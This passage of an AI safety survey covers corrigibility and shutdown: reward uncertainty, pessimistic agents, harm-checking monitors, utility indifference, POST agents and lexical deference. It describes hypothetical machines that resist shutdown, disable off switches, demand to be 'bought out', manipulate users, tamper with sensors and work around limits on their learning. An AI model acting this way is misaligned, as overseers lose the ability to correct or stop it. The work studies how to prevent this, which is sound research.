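Human agreements suggest that such gaps are normal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between the designer and the machine. A *complete contract* would specify what each side gets in every possible circumstance. People can rarely write one, because they can't imagine every circumstance, spelling out even the foreseeable ones takes too much effort, and courts can't verify some of them. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of the COVID lockdowns, which contracts covered only loosely, if at all.

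Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for a designer to consider each one.

Some contracts have deliberate gaps because both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Designers could similarly plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives conditions under which this works. A proxy covering the attributes that currently matter most leads to real improvement as long as the world stays close to the state for which the human wrote it. When the world moves too far from that state, the human must change the proxy or stop the machine. Repeating this process guarantees overall improvement, provided the machine doesn't change the world faster than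 people can react.

The proof assumes that people can stop the machine and rewrite its incentives. It explains why people would keep wanting to correct the machine without giving the machine a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a powerful machine with a stake in the old reward might have to be "bought out", much as a contractor may demand payment before agreeing to new terms. They also suggest that people could judge a machine by its willingness to ask, since a misaligned machine loses more from human intervention. But a machine could pass a simple version of this test by asking only about decisions where it had little to lose.

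An agent doesn't always need to ask a question when its instructions leave a gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker contracted to carry boxes across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but when a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it because law and custom fill in the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require machines that can interpret a community's norms, including the exceptions. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, for example, nobody may care about the vase.

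A machine that could do this well would need to ask less often. It would still face unexpected situations, but it would resolve more of them by itself, as experienced workers do. Its reason to defer could therefore weaken even though its instructions never became complete.

### Putting limits on learning

If change and new situations leave the machine less uncertain than designers want, designers could limit what it learns from its evidence. This limit is justified if it represents an error the machine might actually be making.

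One method is to discount old evidence. Suppose the milk robot starts at even odds and gives yesterday's choice 90 percent of the weight of today's, the choice before that 81 percent, and so on. An endless run of oat-milk mornings then adds up to at most ten doublings of the odds, which caps them at 1,024 to 1. With payoffs of 1 and −1, this keeps Δ from falling below about 0.001.

Discounting old observations is correct if the owner's taste drifts, but it loses good evidence if the taste is fixed. In the random-walk model, ordinary Bayesian updating cuts the weight of every past observation by about 9.5 percent with each new one, so an observation loses half its weight after about seven more.

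*Tempering* raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1/7, a morning of oat milk multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and a week of such mornings doubles them. This is about right for an owner who chooses one kind of milk each week, because the seven mornings reflect a single choice. But a fixed power only slows learning, as overstating the noise does, and the odds still grow without limit. A robot that has the wrong idea of how preferences lead to choices will also still reach the same wrong answer, only later.

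A designer could also reserve some probability for rewards that nobody has thought of. To update this reserve, the machine must assume something about how a person with an unknown reward would behave. The robot that saw 18 mornings of coffee and 12 of tea became almost sure that its owner wanted coffee, although the owner wanted hot chocolate. Suppose it had reserved 1 percent for "something else", under which the owner makes each drink half the time, and split the rest evenly between coffee and tea. It would then have considered "something else" about 125 times as likely as coffee.

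That is a sound use of Bayes' rule, and it helps when all the listed hypotheses fit badly, but the reserve shrinks when one of them fits well. With the same 1 percent reserve and the rest split evenly between the two milks, thirty mornings of oat milk would reduce the reserve to about four in a million, even if one shopping mistake caused all thirty.

The designer could instead keep the reserve fixed. In effect, the machine would assume that the unknown reward predicts the same evidence as its other hypotheses do on average. This doubt gives the machine no reason to defer unless it also assumes that people would react differently if the unknown reward were true.

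Suppose the machine on the derelict land reserves 2 percent probability for a reward it hasn't thought of, under which building would leave people 260 worse off than shutting down, the same loss as on the burial ground. The machine assumes that people would always press the button in that case, and would otherwise press it by mistake 10 percent of the time. Under the rewards it has thought of, continuing is still worth 35 more than shutting down. Leaving the button alone prevents an expected loss of 5.2, while mistaken presses lose about 3.4, so Δ is about 1.8 and the machine leaves the button alone. With a reserve of 1 percent, Δ would be about −0.9 and the machine would disable the button.

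The result depends heavily on a number the designer chose. Evidence could support that number, such as a record of how often similar projects ran into something nobody had foreseen. But each day that people could press the button and don't is evidence against the unknown reward, so a machine that updates correctly will lower its reserve on a familiar project. It should raise the reserve again when the project moves to a new place, for the same reason that the robot trained without lava should be unsure about lava.

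A capable machine has no reason to remove a doubt that follows from its own beliefs. If it thinks that tastes drift, it will expect to make worse decisions by giving last year's choices full weight. But if it believes that its owner's taste is fixed and its software discounts the evidence anyway, Good's theorem implies that it should expect to do at least as well by using the lost evidence, provided that recovering it takes no resources. It might keep a tally in a file that the discounting doesn't affect, or write another program to do the full calculation, and then act on the result. The same applies to a reserve that the designer keeps fixed despite the machine's own evidence. A simple household robot would be unlikely to find such a workaround. The designer of a more capable machine would need some other way to stop it from getting around the limit.

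## Cautious action at high confidence

If designers can't keep a machine in doubt, they could let its confidence rise and make its decisions cautious instead. The simplest version needs no new decision rule, because a machine that maximises expected value already takes more care when more is at stake. Other versions give extra weight to bad possibilities or let the machine leave two options unranked. The value of each version depends on whether its caution also fades as evidence accumulates, and whether the machine can still do anything useful.

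### How far high stakes protect deference

Suppose a machine is 99.9999 percent sure that people would be glad to have a marsh drained, in which case draining it is worth 1 to them. Otherwise, they regard the marsh as irreplaceable, and draining it is worth −10 million. Draining it at once has an expected value of about 1 − 10 = −9, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If asking first reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5 and people answer correctly, asking has an expected value of about 0.5. The machine should therefore ask, even though it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

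Suppose it makes twenty more observations, each twice as probable if people don't mind losing the marsh as if they do. Its doubt shrinks about a million-fold, and the expected loss from draining falls from 10 to about 0.00001. Draining at once is now worth almost exactly 1, so asking first is no longer better. Five observations would have been enough, because asking is better only while the doubt is above one in 20 million.

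Higher stakes only slightly delay the point at which the machine stops asking. If the harm were a thousand times worse, the machine would need only about ten more observations. It would keep asking forever only if the harm doubled with every observation.

High stakes do more to keep a machine cautious when relevant evidence is scarce. If people's everyday choices show almost nothing about whether they would miss the marsh, the machine, like the robot that trained without lava, still has a reason to ask.

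Human error also has a milder effect here than in the off-switch game. At the original level of doubt, if more than about 4.5 percent of people's answers are wrong, the machine does best to stop asking and leave the marsh alone, which doesn't override anyone.

Shah makes a similar argument on a much larger scale. A superintelligent machine might have billions of years in which to improve the universe, so a thousand years of study would take up at most about a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it yielded even one bit of information about the reward that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

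This is a good reason to expect such a machine to study the reward very thoroughly. But it could do so while resisting shutdown, as Yudkowsky's machine does, and more study would not help it find the true reward if its prior had left that reward out.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A stricter rule would judge each action by the worst reward function that the machine considers possible. The robot with the box of old letters would never throw it out, however sure it became, because there would always be some chance that the owner treasures the letters. It wouldn't ask the owner either, because leaving the box is worth 0 whatever the owner wants, while asking is worth −0.05 if the answer is no. The rule makes the robot cautious without making it defer, which fits Neth's point that agents of this kind may turn down information.

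The rule would also make a machine useless if it applied to every possible reward function. A prior broad enough to include the truth probably includes a reward function under which making coffee is a disaster, and another under which failing to make it is one. Designers therefore restrict the rule to *plausible* reward functions, and fewer remain plausible as evidence accumulates.

Researchers already use such rules to train language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three reward models score one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. Averaging favours the second answer. Taking the lowest score favours the first, as does the variance rule if the multiple is large enough.

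This caution weakens with more data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a rule that picks the answer with the highest *lower confidence bound*, a deliberately low estimate of its reward. The gap in reward between this choice and the best one shrinks like 1/√n as the number of observations, n, grows.

Too much pessimism also worsens results. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models against a learned reward and measured quality with a separate reward model. A standard worst-case rule reached a peak score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a common training method that optimises the learned reward without allowing for errors in it. A rule that minimised the worst-case regret reached 1.43.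 Regret is the gap between a policy's performance and that of the best policy under the same reward function, so a reward function that scores every answer badly doesn't put any particular answer at a disadvantage.

The designer must still decide how much error in the learned reward to allow for. Wang and colleagues prove that as this allowance shrinks, their rule follows the learned reward. As it grows, the rule moves towards giving every possible response the same probability, which for a language model would mean random text.

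### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that is pessimistic about how the world works as well as about rewards. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict both what it will observe and what reward it will receive. The agent chooses a policy as follows:

1. It takes its most probable world-models, in order, until they cover more than a fraction β of its total belief, such as 95 percent.
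2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. At each step, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's modeled policy has a higher value in that world-model than the agent's own worst-case value, by more than a random margin. It also defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

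Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Its deference fades, as in the off-switch game, but some of its caution remains.

Let E be an event that has never happened. Imagine a world-model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and let w be its prior probability. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

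(1 − β) / w.

The bound holds because the true model and the imagined one make identical predictions until E happens. No evidence before then can change the odds between them, just as watching the old kitchen could not show whether the owner loved drinking coffee or grinding it. An agent that maximises expected reward would average over its models, but the pessimistic agent avoids E for as long as the imagined model stays in its set.

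The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, but E must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. If the agent has never disabled its off switch, doing so would be such an event, and a high enough β would make it unlikely however confident the agent became about everything else. The theorem gives no protection after the event has happened once.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world-model has a prior of 1 in 100, and the imagined one is about a thousand times less probable. To keep the risk of causing E below 1 percent, β must be at least 0.9999999. A long period in which only the mentor acts would help. If it raised the true model's probability to one half, a β of about 0.999995 would be enough.

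Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real. But far fewer patterns are 99.9995 percent likely to be real. The theorem also applies to good and bad novelty alike, so an agent that avoids causing the first poisoning of a river may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease.

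The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism would discourage tampering. In one world-model, the reward might be whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and in another, it might be how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that finds both plausible would value seizing it at no more than its value under the second model, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter warn that this argument needs more rigour.

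The exact agent is intractable, and its guarantees hold only if the true world is among its models. There is also no limit on how long it might take to match the mentor.

Designers often want deference to fade. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for an agent that becomes self-sufficient but still avoids disaster. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round because small risks add up. A 0.1 percent risk in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

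Plaut and colleagues assume that a mentor's answer carries over to similar situations. Even under this assumption, they prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor could have avoided. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that standard methods can learn, the agent's rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor can both go to zero.

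### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

A separate program could check each action before a machine takes it and block those that might do harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees. The highest estimate of the risk can never be too low, but it may come from a member whose theory is far-fetched.

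They propose two ways to limit attention to plausible theories. One is for independent observations from a single source. For a given action, the checker finds the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ).

If the true theory has a positive prior, then after enough observations the probability of harm under this cautious theory is at least as high as under the true theory. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

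The other method also works when observations depend on each other or their source changes. The checker goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those before it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never too low, however long the process runs. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior has probability at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior.

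Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Under them, the chance that an action does harm is 0.1, 20 and 90 percent respectively. The most probable theory is true, and each new observation halves the odds of each other theory relative to it. For a 95 percent guarantee whichever theory is true, α must be just under 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The estimates then change as follows.

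| New observations | Average over the theories | Method for independent data | Method for any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The cautious methods delay approval by only a few observations when the checker blocks any action with an estimated risk above 1 percent. The checker allows this action after two observations if it uses the average, five if it uses the method for independent data, and eight if it uses the method for any data.

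Their caution can last when two theories predict the same evidence. For example, one theory might be about whether harm has happened, and another about whether a sensor has *recorded* it. While the sensor works, no evidence can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the checker probably keeps both, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensor if the theory about harm itself counts tampering as harm.

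In a simulation, Bengio and colleagues had an agent choose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward that was too high caused an explosion and ended the run. With α near 0, the checker rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a checker that used the average.

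Even a checker that used the true theory did badly when the limit was too loose, since a 10 percent risk in each of 25 actions adds up to a 93 percent chance of an explosion. Limiting overestimates of harm remains an open problem.

The same approach can deal with ambiguous safety rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. As a checker, it would block an action if any plausible reading of a safety rule made a violation too likely. More computing power would bring its estimates closer to the correct Bayesian posterior, reducing calculation errors but not filling gaps in the evidence.

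*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that compares releasing an answer with withholding it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.1, the system withholds any answer that raises the odds by more than about 10 percent, even if they rise only from one in a million to 1.2 in a million. The design ignores changes below a fixed minimum probability, but otherwise the system stays cautious even when the overall risk is small. It becomes less cautious if it grows confident that releasing the answer makes no difference to the risk.

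Answers that each pass this test could still be dangerous together. If their effects added up, a hundred answers that each raised the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by just under 0.1 could multiply those odds by about 22,000. The design therefore needs a separate limit for the whole series.

The paper also bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite these checks. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, times the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues, but doesn't prove, that both numbers should be small, mainly because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If harm required 10,000 independent errors, each with a 1 percent chance, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the errors of Kohli's nine language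 models were far from independent. The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal could still go undetected.

### Options that a machine cannot rank

A machine could also use a set of priors instead of a single one. It would update each prior by Bayes' rule and prefer one option to another only if that option had a higher expected value under all the updated distributions. When the ranking depended on the prior, it could ask a person.

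Suppose the milk robot's priors for oat milk range from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and its owner takes oat milk every morning. From the tenth morning to the nineteenth, some priors favour oat milk and others still favour cow's milk, so the robot asks. From the twentieth, they all favour oat milk, and the robot stops asking. If the set contained every prior between 0 and 1, some prior would always have started low enough to favour cow's milk, so the robot would never learn enough to pour without asking.

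Some disagreements reflect conflicting values rather than missing evidence. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* starts from proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations, which show that several appealing principles can contradict each other. Principles that favour adding happy people and sharing welfare equally can imply, step by step, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one, while another principle ranks the small population higher.

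Eckersley suggests giving machines a *partial order*, which allows two outcomes to be incomparable as well as better, worse or equal. Suppose the principles imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Leaving only C and A unranked does not remove the contradiction, because the other two comparisons still imply that A is better than C. Eckersley proves that any such cycle must contain at least two uncertain comparisons.

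More data about people's choices wouldn't fill these gaps in the machine's partial order, because they come from a conflict between principles. The machine could therefore have the gaps at any level of confidence and still make coffee, as long as it ranks coffee above tea. But it might also rank carrying on above shutting down, and then gaps elsewhere in the order wouldn't stop it from resisting shutdown.

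Eckersley also considers a probability distribution over complete rankings, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better and a 30 percent chance that B is. This is closer to ordinary reward uncertainty. Every complete ranking must break at least one of the three principles in the cycle, so the machine can't be more than two-thirds sure of each principle at the same time. But evidence could still make it certain of one ranking, which would mean giving up at least one of the principles.

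A partial order also doesn't determine what to do when two options are incomparable. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he considers none of them ideal. Choosing at random can lead to a worse result over several steps. Suppose an owner can't rank visiting a relative against volunteering, even when the visit comes with a free bus ticket. A robot that chooses at random might swap the visit with the ticket for volunteering, then swap volunteering for the visit without the ticket, which leaves the owner worse off than at the start.

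Asking a person would avoid this if the person kept track of the earlier choices. But the partial order doesn't rank asking above the alternatives, so the designer would have to add a rule requiring the machine to ask.

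## Accepting the end of deference, or giving it another basis

If a machine will ask for help only when a rule requires it, designers could make deference a rule, or give the machine a preference for deferring that holds however sure it becomes. Some see no need for this, because a machine that has learned what people want would serve them well without deferring.

### If the machine has learned the right reward

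Shah defends the end of deference by comparing it to parenting. Parents who care about a toddler won't act on its angry wish that they were dead. Similarly, a machine that has correctly learned what people want may refuse to switch off because refusing serves them better. According to Shah, people commonly fear machines that pursue a fixed reward because they expect the reward to be wrong. A machine that has studied the reward for long enough should get it right, unless its designers made a mistake about which rewards are possible or how rewards lead to behaviour.

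Shah doesn't present this as a way to build safe machines, since nobody knows how to get those two things right. Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". A slightly wrong model of behaviour might even lead to catastrophe, but Shah is unsure, because people give so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered.

A commenter replied that a machine could easily misread such evidence if it learned only from what people do. In the usual models, people are more likely to do what they value more, but nobody is likely to spend today writing a short program that brings about a humane utopia, however much they would value one. Shah answered that a realistic machine would also learn from what people say, and people can say they would hate to be enslaved. Both agreed that the lack of an off switch leaves less room for error.

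People may have no control over such a machine even when everything goes well. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse for the user. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It is still shutdown aligned, because it has worked out what the user values and shuts down when it should.

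### Telling a correct machine from a mistaken one

People can't tell from a machine's refusal to shut down whether it has learned the right reward, because a machine that would build on the burial ground refuses for the same reason.

Suppose they are 95 percent sure that their machine has learned the right reward. Using the figures from the derelict land example, a machine that never accepts shutdown is then worth about 80 on average, compared with 60 for leaving it off. Accepting the end of deference can therefore be reasonable if no better design is available.

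A working off switch would be better still, because people may recognise the mistake only when the diggers reach the graves, and a switch would let them stop the machine then. Suppose they always press it in that case, and press it by mistake 10 percent of the time when the machine is right. The average result is then about 90.

The switch is therefore worth almost 10 to people, while the machine calculates that it loses 3.5. They disagree because people allow for a 5 percent chance that the machine is wrong about what they want, which the machine rules out. That is a strong reason not to let the machine decide whether to keep the switch.

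### Uncertainty as a stopgap

Christiano understands Russell to hope that cognitive science will keep up with AI. If it does, uncertainty would have to prevent mistakes only while each machine was still learning.

This helpful period could be short. Suppose the machine on the derelict land thinks people are equally likely to want a wetland or housing, and can get clues that are right three times in four. If it can't resist shutdown while it learns, one clue is enough to make it prefer building to shutting down. If people could achieve 95 without the machine, it would need four clues in a row that agreed. Uncertainty therefore remains a safeguard for longest when the machine is not much better than people at the job, which is also when people can most easily do without the machine.

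Vendrov still thinks a stopgap would be valuable, because it would let people safely use more capable machines and gain time for further research. Another commenter asked why designers shouldn't first fit the prior to human preferences and inspect the result before putting it into a superintelligent machine. Vendrov agreed that they should do this as far as they can, but would still leave the machine with some uncertainty, since they are unlikely to fit the prior completely. Inspecting the prior would help with the problem of the confident, mistaken machine, provided people can understand what they are inspecting.

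Christiano is less hopeful about what uncertainty adds. People so obviously don't want to be murdered that a capable machine is unlikely to kill everyone because it was unsure whether they wanted to live. Christiano finds it more plausible that a machine could learn to be corrigible directly, as one of the things people want from it. Its deference would then not depend on being unsure what else they want.

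### Paying the machine for shutting down

The idea of making a machine indifferent to its own shutdown goes back to Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against humanity. An intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it had no preference about whether the explosives went off.

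Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out a version for a machine that takes an action a, sees whether anyone presses its shutdown button, and then acts again. Its utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button,

U_S + f(a) if someone does.

Here U_N is the designers' first attempt at stating their goal, and U_S rewards shutting down. The correction f(a) makes the two cases equally attractive:

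f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

On the derelict land, the correction is 95 − 60 = 35. The machine now calculates that a mistaken press loses nothing, so Δ rises from −3.5 to 0. If disabling the button takes any effort, the machine leaves it alone. This remains true when the machine is certain of its reward, and even when that reward is wrong, because the machine on the burial ground receives the same compensation.

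A fixed reward for a button press would not work. If the reward is too low, the machine tries to prevent the press. If it is too high, the machine tries to cause one, perhaps by doing harm until people reach for the button. The reward also has to change with the machine's prospects, because a machine that had just won the lottery, for example, would have more to lose.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in their own version. One is that the machine has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy construction equipment, and adding a function that stops the equipment safely would take an extra minute. The machine leaves the function out, because the correction cancels whatever the machine would lose in a shutdown, and even a tiny gain in U_N is then enough reason to save the minute.

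The other fault is that the machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The machine can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, it plans as if the coin will land heads, and values this plan at 10. By the same reasoning, it could take very risky gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed.

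According to Carey and Everitt, a later variant called *causal indifference* avoids both faults. The machine evaluates each plan as if something outside its control had set the button, which leaves the coin's odds unchanged and makes the arm useless. The machine also has a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building other machines that ignore the button. But unlike the uncertain robot in the off-switch game, which gains when the human makes a better choice, it has no reason to make sure that people are well informed when they decide.

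### A small module with the final word

Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that works even when the prior, the reward function or the list of possible actions contains serious mistakes. Carey proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Ideally, programmers could rigorously verify its code, which they can't do for a whole theory of human values. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's work, adds that designers need these extra defences even if the machine learns its utility function.

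The module must be able to override the actions of the rest of the system. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and must have some small incentive to keep it.

Verifying the module guarantees only that it will work while it is in place. The machine on the derelict land still expects to gain 35 by avoiding a shutdown, so it has an incentive to remove the module even if the code is flawless. Soares and colleagues object to designs that restrain a machine that already has an incentive to resist. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

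Designers could combine the module with utility indifference and give the machine a small reward for keeping the module intact. With a reward of 1, it would turn down a gain of 0.5 from using the module's parts elsewhere, but would accept a gain of 2. A very large reward might lead it to use its resources to check the module repeatedly. Carey thinks a system meeting all three conditions is feasible within an assistance game, but does not construct one.

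Exact indifference also leaves the machine's choice undefined whenever shutdown is an option. Carey considers letting the human break such ties, but the machine would then defer in every decision that affected its chance of being shut down, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training a machine to have no preference about when people shut it down. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the machine, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the machine has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

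In Thornley's sense, an agent lacks a preference between two options when it chooses between them at random. This differs from finding them equally good, because improving one may not settle the choice, as with the free bus ticket added to the visit to a relative. A machine that ranks all its options on one scale can be neutral about shutdown only when there is an exact tie. Any small change will break that tie, which POST does not require.

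Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such a machine maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length of life. Suppose it can spend 1 to disable its button, raising the chance of a ten-year life from 10 to 90 percent.

| | Value if shut down after one year | Value if shut down after ten years | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 19 |
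| Disable it | 9 | 99 | 90 |

An ordinary machine disables the button, but Thornley's compares the options at each length, finds that disabling the button is worse by 1 in both cases, and leaves it alone. The values could measure housing, paperclips or anything else, so the method can work even if the machine has learned the wrong reward. But it protects the button only if disabling it lowers the values. If the button's parts were useful enough to add 1 in both cases, the machine would take it apart.

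Thornley expects POST to be easier to teach than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgements. A machine may avoid shutdown by pleasing the user, for example, but not by manipulating them. To teach POST, trainers prevent a machine from remembering which trajectories it picked earlier and lower its reward when it keeps picking ones of the same length, so it learns to choose the length at random.

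A machine that does not rank some of its options can make bad trades, as when the household robot gave up a free bus ticket. Thornley answers that the machine can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method wastes too much of a machine's ability. Carissa Cullen and colleagues used it to train simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents came close to the best possible score for each length while choosing almost evenly between lengths. But suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An agent that always extends the game gets 100, while a perfectly neutral one, choosing each length half the time, averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare it only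 with the best agent at each length. They acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

Thorstad also argues that a machine that cares about human preferences may stop when people ask it to, much as a dog drops something it would rather eat. Thornley's proposal is for cases where training has failed to produce such a machine. The proposal covers only shutdown, not other corrections, and it gives up the main attraction of reward uncertainty, which is that the machine stops because people may know better.

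### Ranking deference above the task

Designers could also make the machine value deference more than its task. With ordinary weights, a valuable enough task can still outweigh deference. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 1,000, the machine will disobey it for a project worth 1,001. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore gives obeying the order *lexical priority*, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The priority depends on what the human has asked for, so the machine has no reason to shut down unprompted. The paper concedes that a machine would find this priority hard to learn from preference data.

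Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar result with finite weights by limiting how much the task can be worth. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference is +1 if the machine waits for approval and −1 if it acts or shuts down without it.
2. Switch access is a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
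3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the machine says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. Task reward lies between −B and B.

If the weights are α₁ to α₅, the most important condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Acting without approval lowers the deference score by 2. It could raise truthfulness by at most 2, caution by at most 1 and the task reward by at most 2B. The condition ensures that the weighted loss is larger than these weighted gains combined. For example, with B = 1 and weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, waiting scores higher by at least 68 − 44 − 21 − 2 = 1. This calculation doesn't include any probabilities, so the machine waits no matter how confident it is.

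With similar conditions on the other weights, Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and keeps side effects as small as possible. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. This holds even if the human makes mistakes, but the result may then be bad for people. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops every action that looks worse than shutdown and that shutting down does no harm on average.

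The theorem for many rounds limits the probability of a violation when the machine has learned the five utilities imperfectly, but only if the machine is extremely short-sighted. The discount factor must be below 1/11, so a reward one step away counts for less than an eleventh of the same reward now. Widening the gaps between the weights, as Nayebi suggests for machines that plan further ahead, doesn't extend the theorem to them, because the future rewards that might lead a machine to commit a violation grow along with the weights. The design may still work for such machines, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is even narrower, since it requires the expected task reward never to fall below the highest that a single round can give.

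Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a hacked machine will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Unlike a machine that defers because it is uncertain, one that always waits for approval can't act alone when that would be better for everyone. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always waits and can't describe the code earns 1 on average, instead of 7/4. If it can truthfully report the type of code, waiting earns 2, so good communication can remove the loss. But a self-driving car built this way would also wait for a toddler's approval, unless the designer specified whose approval counts.

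The designer must also define deference, truth and a working switch correctly, because the machine treats those definitions as certain. The 2025 paper calls the design "implementable" and suggests ways to measure each utility in a language model. In a later version of the paper, Nayebi says the design isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Deference as a stated rule

Current language models have no explicit probability distribution over possible reward functions. Shah gives this as the main reason for not working on assistance games, which need such a distribution over an enormous space of rewards. Shah expects deep learning to produce very capable machines before anyone has good methods for handling distributions of that size.

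Deep learning searches for a program that does well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. Designers can reward behaviour on the training examples, but they don't write the reasoning behind it. A program that is unsure what people want and one that has only learned to ask at the right moments might behave identically in training.

Developers instead state deference as a rule. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft, published in September, that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

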